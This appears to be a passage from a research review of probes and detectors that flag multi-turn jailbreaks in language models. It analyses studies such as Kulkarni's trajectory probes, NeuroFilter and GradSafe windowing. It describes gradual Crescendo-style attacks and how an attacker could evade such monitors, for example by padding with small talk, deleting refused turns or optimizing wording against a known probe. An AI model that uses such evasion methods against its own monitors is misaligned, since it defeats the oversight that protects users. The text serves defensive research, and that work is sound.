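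They steered the model along the direction while asking the topic questions, once with no conversation and once after the full conversation. With no conversation, steering made the model more inclined to answer yes to both sets of questions. The same steering made it more inclined to answer no after the chakra conversation, but still more inclined to answer yes after the consciousness conversation. The appendix shows the size of the changes only as arrows in a chart, without values, so the evidence is mainly about the sign of the effect.

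One reversal in two conversations shows that a test on short prompts cannot guarantee how a vector will act later, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often reversals happen. The steering also affected a yes/no bias, whereas a jailbreak defense would usually steer toward refusal, and no one has shown a refusal vector reversing in this way. A developer would still have to test the chosen vector deep into conversations, separately from any after-effects on later turns.

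### A refusal gate after one harmless exchange

A smaller experiment gave a more reassuring result. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, describe a method that steers a reply toward refusal and then toward a safe alternative, but only when a gate fires. The gate compares the hidden state at the last token of the input with a refusal direction and averages the result over all L layers:

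s = (1/L) Σₗ cos(hₗ, vₗ)

It activates when s is above zero. The refusal direction vₗ is the difference between the model's average hidden state on harmful prompts it refused and its average on harmful prompts it answered. Because both sets of prompts are harmful, the direction should depend less on harmful content than one that contrasts harmful with harmless prompts.

The researchers sent Llama 3.1 8B 200 harmful prompts from two standard collections, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. They sent each prompt alone and then again after a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply. The gate fired on 93.0% of the prompts sent alone and 89.5% of those sent after the exchange, a net loss of seven prompts. Most of the loss came from MaliciousInstruct, where the rate fell from 94% to 88%. On JailbreakBench it fell from 92% to 91%.

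This is a mild test. The final message repeats the original harmful request word for word, whereas the last message of a gradual attack may not name the harmful content at all. The preceding exchange is short and harmless, and it does not draw the model into a role or lead it to produce part of the forbidden answer. No one adapted the exchange to the model's replies. The test resembles the factuality experiments that asked a generic question after a conversation, where the direction mostly kept its meaning.

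The two collections were also relatively easy for the gate, which fired on only 76.5% of a wider set of harmful prompts. The two-turn test did not include harmless final requests, so it does not show whether earlier turns cause false alarms. Gradual attacks are a further problem for a gate that depends on the refusal signal. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this signal had almost vanished by the time the harmful request arrived.

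### What carries over to harmful-intent probes

Lampinen and colleagues did not test a probe for harmful intent. Their closest test was of the ethics direction, which they report only for opposite day. To validate a harm probe, a developer might insert openly harmful requests at turn 20 and check that the probe still catches them, but this would be equivalent to testing only the study's generic questions. The developer would also need to test requests that depend on the earlier conversation, because the questions that reversed in the study were the ones related to the conversation.

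In a collection of single prompts, the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones. A probe trained on such data may measure harmfulness, expected refusal or a mixture of the two. This ambiguity matters in a successful gradual attack, because the request is harmful but the model answers it. Training data should therefore include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

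There is less reason to expect a full reversal for harm probes. The fixed harmfulness directions that Husieva and Alvarez tested worked better in late turns than in early ones. Harm probes also often score the user's message before the model replies, while the factuality probe scored an answer that the researchers had supplied. Finally, a dangerous request remains dangerous whatever role the model is playing, although the role does affect whether the model should claim to be conscious. This last point is an argument that no one has tested directly on harm probes.

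Other fixed probes have lasted better. *Don't Ask* (2026) followed probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity through ten turns in eight models. After the first turn, the probes still separated conversations in which the model was told to adopt opposite states in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the separation was statistically significant in 31. It shrank for interest, from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and for impulsivity, from 2.5 to 1.9.

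The scores did drift. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between the first turn and the tenth, mostly between the first two turns. This resembles the second row of the invented example, where the order stays the same but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate. None of these conversations was an attack, so the study shows only that probes do not usually reverse.

### Recalibrating probes by turn

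Researchers could refit or recalibrate a harmfulness probe separately for each turn as the conversation grows, but as of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Husieva and Alvarez come closest, but they fitted their multi-turn direction only to final turns.

The simplest version would change only the threshold. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) does something similar for a model's confidence in its own answers. It groups answers by turn and predicted confidence, then trains an auxiliary model to match the actual accuracy of each group. A similar procedure for harm would need many labeled examples of both attacks and benign conversations at each turn. It would correct a drift in the scores but could not repair a direction that had rotated or reversed.

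A probe has to be refitted if the direction it uses rotates during a conversation. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect missing information, a task unrelated to jailbreaks, then applied them to conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. In three of four models, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55, near or below chance. Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935 across the four models. Their directions were 57 to 81 degrees away from the space spanned by the old ones.

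Much of the improvement may come from the structure of the conversations. They usually start with information missing and end with it complete, and a turn's relative position alone gave an AUROC of 0.934. Among turns with the same number, the refitted probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did about as well. Gradual attacks have the same structure, because the harmful request comes near the end. A refitted harm probe could therefore appear to improve by detecting long conversations, unless the benign conversations are equally long.

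Refitting a probe can also make a direction appear to change. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a system prompt on one unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with a new probe for each version, and from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single fixed probe. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. A study of harm probes by turn would need to report both fixed and refitted probes, since a difference between refitted probes may come from the fitting. But a fixed probe is not always better. When Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on both kinds of trial to a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

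The turn number may be the wrong variable to adjust for. At the last turn of the chakra conversation, the margin was positive for generic questions and negative for topic questions. Reversing the probe there would have corrected its classification of topic questions but made it misclassify generic ones. An attacker can also change the number of turns by adding small talk or deleting refused messages.

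Training one probe on varied conversations avoids the need for a correction at each turn, and a steering experiment suggests that this kind of training can help. *DIAL* (2026) describes a steering method trained on single exchanges, whose effect weakened over ten turns. The researchers then placed one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests. On a test of how well the model expressed a requested concept, the new version scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, compared with 0.75 for the original at the tenth turn. The test did not involve an attacker.

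The evidence is less encouraging for harm probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included escalating conversations and harmless security discussions built to resemble them. The probe they selected for further study missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of multi-turn ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed 8.58% of short attacks and 13.51% of multi-turn ones. Since Gemini also did worse on multi-turn attacks, part of the probe's gap is probably due to those attacks being harder to detect, not to a change in what its direction means.

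## Detecting an attack from the path of hidden states across turns

The probes described so far score one hidden state at a time. Trajectory probes score the movement between states, which may look unusual in a gradual attack even when each state looks ordinary. *Get my drift?* (2024) used this idea before it was applied to conversations, comparing a model's activations before and after the model read outside text to detect instructions hidden in that text.

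Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, applied the idea to multi-turn attacks. Kulkarni hypothesizes that an attacker who builds trust, changes the subject and then escalates has to move the model's hidden state several times, so the state should travel further in total than in a benign conversation. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness". As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a direct critique of the method.

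### Five numbers for each turn

After each user message, the method runs the whole conversation so far through the model and records the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer. This gives one vector vₜ per turn, from which the method computes five features.

| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖ | Distance moved since the previous turn |
| Cosine similarity | cos(vₜ, vₜ₋₁) | How closely the two states point the same way |
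| Cumulative drift | Cₜ = sum of all drifts so far | Total length of the path |
| Acceleration | Latest drift minus the one before | Whether the steps are getting larger |
| Mean drift | Cₜ / (t − 1) | Average length of a step |

The following three-turn conversation has invented states of only two numbers each.

| Turn | State | Drift | Cosine | Cumulative drift | Acceleration | Mean drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
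| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | 5 | 0.994 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The values in the first row are set by convention, since there is no earlier turn to compare with. At the third turn the state moves by (3, 4), a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine is still close to 1 because the state has moved mostly in the direction it already pointed. Drift can therefore be large even when the cosine indicates little change.

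An XGBoost classifier then takes the full hidden state and the five features as input. For Qwen 2.5 32B, this is 5,125 numbers (5,120 + 5). XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and converts the total into a probability that the turn is adversarial. If the probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn, the method flags the whole conversation.

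Cumulative drift can only grow, which is a weakness in long conversations. Suppose a benign chat lasts 20 turns and the state moves by 1 between consecutive turns. Its cumulative drift is 19, about three times the value in the example above, although its mean drift is 1 rather than 3. A threshold on cumulative drift would flag the benign chat first. Mean drift ranks the two correctly, but an attacker could lower it by adding small talk.

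Kulkarni tested a threshold on cumulative drift alone. It caught 99% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of benign conversations. The method therefore needs the trained classifier, and its performance depends on what the classifier learns in training.

### Training data and detection rates

Part of that data is synthetic. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, generated 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. The attacks fall into six categories, such as gradual escalation and trust building. The benign conversations cover similar subjects, including power-grid security and fiction about hacking.

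Kulkarni replayed the conversations to Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and trained a separate probe for each. On held-out synthetic conversations, adding the five features to a snapshot probe raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%. These four models did not write the replies in the transcripts. The detection rate measures how well the probe recognizes a transcript written to look like an attack, regardless of whether the model would have complied. Such a transcript may differ from a conversation in which an attacker adapts to the target's answers.

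The result did not carry over to real conversations. When trained only on synthetic data, the probe flagged 99.1% of benign real chats as attacks, a false positive rate too high for the probe to be useful. The chats came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between the public and various chatbots, most often the older open model Vicuna 13B.

Adding real chats to the training data sharply reduced the rate. The final training set combined the synthetic conversations with 1,200 LMSYS chats and 300 attacks from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks. The table shows results on held-out conversations from the same three sources.

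| Model | Detection, all sources | False positives, all sources | Synthetic: detection / false positives | LMSYS: detection / false positives | SafeDialBench: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.3% | 4.0% | 89.2% / 0.5% | 58.3% / 6.9% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 87.7% | 2.8% | 93.9% / 1.0% | 56.1% / 4.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89.4% | 2.4% | 95.5% / 2.0% | 55.3% / 5.4% | 100% |
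| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.3% | 2.9% | 94.3% / 1.5% | 52.3% / 4.9% | 99.5% |

The best combined result is 89.4% detection at 2.4% false positives, but the false-positive rate is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. The test set has 200 benign synthetic conversations and 634 benign LMSYS chats. The row's false-positive rates of 2.0% and 5.4% on these two groups would give about 38 false alarms in 834 conversations, or 4.6%. The same calculation gives 4.0% to 5.4% for the other three models, again higher than their combined figures. The difference matters in a service where attacks are rare, because most flags would be false alarms.

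The combined detection rate also depends on the mix of sources, because detection was close to perfect on SafeDialBench but only a little over half on LMSYS. In the paper's other tests, LMSYS detection ranged from 47% to 71%.

The low detection rate on LMSYS is weak evidence of how well the probe would detect covert attacks by real users. Kulkarni labeled each message according to whether OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged it. The tool flags messages that are unacceptable by themselves, so a covert attack made up of acceptable messages would be labeled benign, and detecting it would count as a false positive. The flagged conversations also turn harmful earlier than the synthetic attacks. Their first flagged message comes 26% of the way through on average, while the synthetic attacks turn harmful about 81% of the way through.

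Kulkarni compared the probes with detectors that read only text. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same data, caught 95.1% of attacks but flagged 58.6% of benign conversations. Among ready-made tools, PromptGuard caught 19.8% and flagged 16.1%, while Lakera Guard caught 95.2% and flagged 76.3%. The word-frequency classifier is the fairer comparison because the ready-made tools had no training on these sources, but the table reports its results at only one threshold. At a stricter threshold it would catch fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms, and its performance might be much closer to that of the probes.

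### Warning before the harmful request

A defense that steers the model has to act before the harmful reply. Kulkarni measured a probe's lead time as the position of the first adversarial message minus the position where the probe first fires. The model that generated the synthetic messages also labeled each one as benign, pivoting or adversarial. A pivoting message moves the conversation toward the harmful goal without openly asking for it.

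The original attacks averaged 1.9 pivoting messages, and the probe usually fired too late to give any warning. Kulkarni then generated 329 more conversations with a longer build-up, averaging 6.7 pivoting messages.

| Model | Detected early, original | Mean lead, original | Detected early, long build-up | Mean lead, long build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 0.18 | 66% | 1.25 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | 0.31 | 77% | 1.50 |
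| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | 0.22 | 80% | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.13 | 83% | 1.56 |

Some of this improvement would occur even if the probe had learned nothing new from the longer build-up, because it had more chances to fire. Suppose it had a constant chance of firing at each pivoting message. Early detection of 22% in the original attacks would then become

1 − (1 − 0.22)^(6.7/1.9) ≈ 58%

in the longer ones, and 26% would become about 65%. The reported rates are 66% to 83%, so the longer build-up does seem to make each message easier to detect, but by less than the table suggests. The calculation is rough, since it treats every conversation as having the average length.

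A longer conversation also gives more chances for false alarms. Kulkarni describes no benign conversations as long as the extended attacks, so we can't tell how many false alarms would come with the earlier warnings.

The lead times may also be shorter than they look. The published sample conversations count each user message and each model reply as a turn, so a "20-turn" sample has ten user messages, and only three of its six pivoting messages are from the user. If the lead times are counted the same way, a lead of 1.64 turns is less than one full exchange. In another sample, the first message labeled adversarial is the assistant's refusal, and the next openly suspect user message comes after it. The lead is therefore not always counted from the point where harm becomes possible.

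Early warning also varied by type of attack. With the original attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, the probe fired early in 44% of gradual escalations but in only 15% of tool-misuse attacks. In the tool-misuse attacks, the first detection came, on average, after the harmful request. Kulkarni suggests that individual tool requests resemble legitimate ones.

The labels are reasonably consistent. Three other language models relabeled 531 messages from 50 of the conversations without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with the generator, corrected for chance, was 0.66 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pivoting, the category early detection depends on most, was the hardest to label, and the models recovered 65% to 86% of the generator's pivoting labels.

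### Does the probe recognize attacks or their source?

Kulkarni also trained probes with one source left out and tested them on that source. The ranges cover the four models.

| Source left out | Tested on | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | SafeDialBench | 0% | No benign conversations |
| None | All three | 85–89% | 2–4% |

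In the paper's interpretation, each source contains a different kind of attack, so a probe needs examples of all of them. The extreme values suggest that the probes may instead be telling the sources apart rather than detecting attacks. A probe trained without LMSYS flags every LMSYS conversation, including the benign ones. SafeDialBench detection rises from 0% to nearly 100% once the source is in the training data, but every SafeDialBench conversation is labeled as an attack, so a classifier could reach that score by recognizing the benchmark's style. Testing it on benign conversations written in the same style would show whether it does.

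In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran a control of this kind for a related problem, using probes to detect malicious instructions planted in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads. They first fitted a simple classifier to seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of its texts. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test without using the model's hidden states. They then compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the planted text. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of these harmless versions in familiar applications.

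Adding such twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut the rate to 17%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The equivalent for gradual jailbreaks would be to take the first part of an attack and write a benign continuation of the same length. Kulkarni's data contains nothing comparable, since its benign and attack conversations share subjects but not opening turns.

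Labels also made a large difference. With the three-phase labels on individual messages, probes caught 96% to 98% of synthetic attacks at a false positive rate of 0.5% to 2%. With one label for a whole conversation, they caught 100% but flagged 50% to 59% of benign conversations. This is expected, because a single label marks even an attacker's innocent opening question as an attack. Kulkarni concludes that the pivoting label is essential, but the comparison both adds that label and switches from labeling conversations to labeling messages. Labeling each message as benign or adversarial, without a pivoting label, might have prevented most of the false positives.

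Probes also failed to transfer between models. The hidden states of different models can have different sizes, so Kulkarni tested transfer with the five features alone. The average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 50%. A developer would have to collect new hidden states and retrain the probe for each model and after each model update. By comparison, the choice of layer changed accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points.

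### Movement or length

The increase from 76.2% to 93.8% is good evidence that the five features add useful information to a snapshot, at least on synthetic data. It is less clear whether they do so by measuring restlessness. An earlier version of the probe also received the turn number. In an analysis of that version on Gemma, a sparse autoencoder split each hidden state into 65,536 features, which together accounted for 93.9% of the classifier's feature importance. The path features, including the turn number, accounted for the other 6.1%. The turn number alone accounted for 4.6%, about three-quarters of the path features' share.

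Kulkarni then removed the turn number, because detection improved without it. But the classifier can still work it out, because the mean drift is the cumulative drift divided by t − 1:

t = 1 + Cₜ / mean drift

In the worked example, 6/3 = 2, so this is the third turn. Decision trees do not divide one input by another, but they can approximate the quotient by combining thresholds on both. They can therefore still recover the turn number approximately when it is removed from the inputs.

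In the same analysis, deleting the 1,000 most important autoencoder features lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Kulkarni concludes that the path features drive detection, but the result shows only that no small group of content features is necessary, because more than 64,000 other features remained and many of them may carry the same information.

The clearest evidence that path length can stand in for turn count comes from text embeddings, vectors that represent each message's meaning or wording. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and tried to use the shape of each conversation's path to predict whether the attack would succeed. Its classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns from the inputs left the AUROC unchanged and made path length the most important feature. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average,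 while failed ones continued to the limit of eight, so any feature that grew with the number of turns predicted the outcome.

Ozmen and Majumdar then cut all conversations to six turns, which left 2,926. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the shape of the path still carried a modest signal. Some of that signal was present after only two turns, with an AUROC of 0.61. Their study uses no hidden states and compares successful attacks with failed ones instead of attacks with benign chats, so it does not replicate Kulkarni's method. But it shows that a path-based detector can look almost perfect when most of its accuracy comes from conversation length.

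Kulkarni's probes evidently do not treat every long chat as an attack. After training on all three sources, they misclassified 0% to 2.9% of benign LMSYS chats longer than 20 turns, compared with 4.6% to 5.7% of those with ten turns or fewer. But they also caught only 31% to 42% of the flagged conversations in the long group, compared with 53% to 58% in the short one. Kulkarni suggests that long benign chats accumulate so much drift that an attack no longer stands out. The classifier may also have learned that long LMSYS chats are usually benign. Either way, detection is weakest in long conversations, where an attacker has the most room to proceed slowly.

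### Distance along a learned direction

Path length measures how far the hidden state moves and ignores the direction. Kulkarni argues that direction carries no consistent signal and that only distance matters. Husieva and Alvarez's results partly support this, because their learned directions transferred unevenly between attack methods, although they worked well within a single method.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, built a detector that does use direction. They take the change in hidden state between consecutive turns, which they call activation velocity, and train a linear probe w on these changes. The score is the sum of the changes along w. Writing aₜ for the state at turn t, all the intermediate terms cancel:

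Σₖ w·(aₖ − aₖ₋₁) = w·aₜ − w·a₀

The score therefore measures net displacement from the start, not path length. If the state in the worked example returned from (4, 5) to (1, 0), its cumulative drift would rise from 6 to about 11.8, while its net displacement would fall to zero. A long benign chat that wanders in no particular direction would not build up a high score. The equation also shows that, at run time, this detector is a snapshot probe minus a correction for where the conversation started. It uses the earlier turns mostly during training, to learn w.

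The privacy test used an AI agent that holds patient records and talks to someone playing an insurance agent. The benign user asks for information needed for a claim, and the attacker tries to obtain the rest. All 80 conversations had 20 turns, so attacks could not be distinguished from benign conversations by length. Das and Fioretto trained on half of the conversations and detected every attack in the other half within three turns on GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

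They also ran live attacks against agents equipped with the probe, using Crescendo and two other automated methods that the training data did not include. With the original threshold, the probe took up to seven turns to detect all the attacks. With the threshold set to zero, it flagged every Crescendo attack within five turns, but it also flagged one benign conversation for its first eight to ten turns. If the classes were the same size, the test half contained only about 20 benign conversations, so one false alarm is a 5% false positive rate. Detection by the third turn also suggests that the attackers' aims were visible early, which makes these attacks easier to detect than a slow Crescendo attack on a general chatbot.

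The choice between distance and direction may matter less with enough training data, because a classifier can learn which information to keep from earlier turns. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network that updates a summary of the hidden states at every token. The network has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion. Its training data contained more than a million passages from conversations in which an AI agent uses tools, compared with Kulkarni's 2,625 conversations. Each passage has its own label, so a refusal counts as harmless even when it follows a harmful request.

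With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, and a separate language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it before the reply ended, and estimated that the success rate would fall from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers, who had adapted to Beam, had no chance to adapt to the probe.

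### An attacker who knows about the probe

Kulkarni did not test an attacker of that kind either, but simulated one by editing the recorded hidden states:

vₜ′ = (1 − α)vₜ + αvₜ₋₁

At α = 0 the edit has no effect, and at α = 1 it removes all the drift. In the worked example, α = 0.8 would move the third state from (4, 5) to (1.6, 1.8) and reduce the drift from 5 to 1. After each edit, the unchanged probe rescored the conversation using recalculated features. When the edits affected only the adversarial turns, detection fell below 50% at α between 0.8 and 0.9.

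From this, Kulkarni argues that evasion would be self-defeating, because an attacker who suppressed that much movement would barely be steering the model. The simulation cannot confirm this, because the edited states were never put back into the model to test whether the attack still worked. Real attackers can change hidden states only through their choice of words, but they need not shrink every movement equally. They could look for wording that changes only what the probe is sensitive to. Kulkarni considers this out of an attacker's reach, but Kale and Vishwanath cite work showing that someone who knows about a probe can optimize inputs to make the hidden states look harmless.

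Gradual attacks may be hard for such detectors to catch even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that uses the model's gradients, which measure how its output would respond to small changes in its parameters. Over three turns, it had an AUROC of 0.76 on one collection of multi-turn jailbreaks but 0.31 on successful Crescendo attacks, meaning it generally rated those attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. That detector was calibrated on single-turn jailbreaks and is quite different from a trajectory probe. Still, the gap is a reason to test trajectory probes on attacks that succeeded against the model they protect, which Kulkarni's synthetic transcripts do not include.

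Kulkarni also proposes steering the model when the probe detects an attack. This would push the hidden state toward the average benign state within a small set of learned directions, perhaps four to eight, by an amount that depends on the probe's score. The paper gives a formula but reports no experiment. The probe's training data also contains no steered conversations, so its scores could be unreliable on later turns.

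## How much of the conversation a detector should score

A detector running during a conversation can score only the newest message, a sliding window of recent messages, or everything said so far. Scoring more text may help catch an attack that builds up over several turns, but it also brings in more harmless material. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, by Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison, varying the window while keeping the scoring rule fixed. Its detector uses gradients, which depend on hidden states but are a different internal signal, so the results apply only indirectly to hidden-state probes.

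### A score built from gradients

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, developed the scoring rule for single prompts. They append the reply "Sure" to a prompt and compute the model's loss, which is high when the model gives that reply a low probability. The score compares the gradient of this loss with a stored reference:

S(x) = cos(gradient for prompt x, average gradient for unsafe prompts)

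If the reference were (3, 4), a prompt with gradient (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96, and one with gradient (4, −3) would score 0.

Building the reference takes only four prompts, two unsafe and two safe. Xie and colleagues divided the weight matrices of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns, and kept those where the gradients of unsafe prompts resembled each other and the gradients of safe prompts did not. A prompt's score is its average cosine similarity to the reference over these rows and columns. Without further training, this detector outperformed Llama Guard on two collections of single prompts.

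### Extending the score to a conversation

Sheta and colleagues count each user message as a turn and leave out the model's replies. They join W consecutive user messages into one text, score it, and repeat this for a window ending at each message. The conversation receives the highest score:

conversation score = maxₜ S(messages t − W + 1 to t)

With five messages and a window size of W = 3, the windows contain messages 1, 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With W = 1, the detector scores each message alone and keeps the highest score, so a suspicious second message still counts when the fifth arrives. A filter that scores only the newest message and discards earlier scores would be weaker, but the researchers did not test one. They did test the opposite extreme from W = 1, joining all the user messages and scoring them once.

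The attacks were 537 human-written conversations from the MHJ collection. For the main benign set, the researchers took 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and matched their lengths to those of the attacks. They also had 183 benign conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about ordinary subjects such as cooking and travel. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the synthetic set and applied it to WildChat to test whether it would carry over to real use.

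| Benign conversations | Text scored | AUROC | False positive rate at the synthetic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Three-message windows | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| WildChat | Three-message windows | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| Synthetic | Full history | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| WildChat | Full history | 0.74 | 90.7% |

A detector that looked nearly perfect on synthetic data would have flagged nine out of ten real conversations. Kulkarni's trajectory probes failed in much the same way when trained only on synthetic data.

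The synthetic set was easier partly because its conversations were polished and on topic, while real users write role plays, ambiguous requests and emotional messages. The synthetic conversations were also mostly two messages long, so the attacks had more windows than they did and more chances to reach a high maximum. Length can't explain the whole gap, because scoring the full history takes no maximum and shows almost the same drop.

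The choice of threshold probably raised the false positive rate. The researchers chose it to maximize the F1 score on a set in which about three-quarters of the conversations were attacks. Such a mix favors a low threshold, because false alarms on the few benign conversations lower the F1 score only slightly. However, a manual check found some jailbreak templates among the WildChat conversations labeled benign, so a few of the apparent false positives may be correct detections.

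### Short windows on Llama, and a reversal on Qwen

The next table shows the AUROC for each window size, using the WildChat conversations as the comparison set throughout. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful attacks that the researchers generated against Llama.

| User messages per window | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
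| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.757 | not reported | 0.565 |
| 5 | 0.750 | not reported | 0.563 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Full history, scored once | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, longer windows made the MHJ attacks harder to detect. At a 10% false positive rate, scoring single messages caught 50.8% of attacks, compared with 40.0% for three-message windows and 32.0% for the full history. The pattern was stronger in conversations with at least seven user messages, where single messages reached an AUROC of 0.86 and the full history 0.74. Seven-message windows did no better than the full history, even though they keep the highest window score, as the shorter windows do, so the amount of text in each window seems to matter more than taking the maximum.

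However, some of the attacks in MHJ are not gradual. It includes 146 direct requests and 156 attacks that disguise their wording, and in many of these a single message may contain most of the harmful intent. Scoring single messages worked best for all six tactics with enough examples to compare.

The Crescendo results are much worse. Scoring single messages was no better than guessing, and with every longer window the detector ranked successful attacks below ordinary conversations. This failure is more worrying because the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Many real users write messages that look more suspicious than the attackers' opening questions. Sheta and colleagues found that these were typically historical, fictional or policy questions in neutral, formal language.

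Conversation length may explain part of the Crescendo result. The researchers attempted 200 attacks, but 51 crashed when the attacking model's prompt exceeded a size limit. The crashed runs were probably the longer ones, and the remaining 149 averaged only 3.1 user messages. The WildChat sample matched the lengths of the MHJ attacks, so more than half of it consisted of medium or long conversations, which had more windows that could produce a high maximum. But scoring the full history involves no maximum, and its AUROC was still only 0.316, so the wording of the attacks must account for much of the problem.

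The gradient score seems to barely work on Qwen 2.5 7B at any window size, even though the researchers built a separate reference for that model. All the Qwen results are close to chance. Scoring the full history gave the highest AUROC, contrary to the pattern of short windows doing better, but this is weak evidence for using more context. The 95% confidence intervals for single messages and the full history overlap. At a 10% false positive rate, where random flagging would catch 10% of attacks, single messages caught 14.5% and the full history 9.7%.

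### Leaving out the model's replies

The detector may have failed on Crescendo more because its input omits the model's replies than because of its window size. Crescendo messages refer back to those replies, and joining ten user messages does not supply them. In the earlier example of the unreleased novel, the detector would receive the request for a longer version of the previous answer, but not the answer itself.

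A text classifier, Llama Guard 3, had the same difficulty. When Sheta and colleagues gave it only the user messages of the Crescendo attacks, its AUROC was 0.14 for single messages and 0.19 for the full history. The failure is therefore not limited to detectors that use gradients. These scores are weak evidence of how Llama Guard performs in its intended use, where it can read both sides of the conversation.

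The researchers left out the model's replies so that the detector could act before the model produces anything harmful. This justifies leaving out the upcoming reply, but earlier replies already exist when the new message arrives, so a detector could include them and still act in time. A hidden-state probe includes earlier replies automatically if it runs on the model's own processing of the conversation.

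Tests of a separate text classifier suggest that reading both sides of the conversation helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defenses against requests for help with weapons. An older system judged the user's input and the model's output separately, and its successor judges the output together with the input. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in about 226,000 on the newer one. The newer system's rate is roughly half the older one's, but it rests on only two cases, and the systems protected different Claude models.

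### Dilution and the choice of pooling

Sheta and colleagues attribute the results on Llama to dilution. If one message carries the signal, every harmless message in the same window adds unrelated material. Pooling, which combines many scores into one, can also dilute the signal. The table compares two pooling rules on invented conversations of ten messages each.

| Conversation | Mean | Maximum |
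|---|---|---|
| Attack with one risky message at 0.90 and nine benign ones at 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Benign discussion of security, with all ten messages at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Benign chat with one odd phrase at 0.95 and nine messages at 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Gradual attack, with all ten messages at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the mean is (0.90 + 9 × 0.10)/10 = 0.18, so the attack ranks below the harmless discussion of security. Maximum pooling keeps the risky message at 0.90 whatever surrounds it. But it also gives the odd phrase the highest score of all, and longer conversations are more likely to contain such phrases. A threshold that suits three-message chats may therefore produce too many false alarms in thirty-message chats.

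Neither rule helps with the last row, where ten moderately suspicious messages score no higher than one would. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average cannot exceed the highest score it includes. If every message scores below the threshold, the conversation does too, however long the attack continues.

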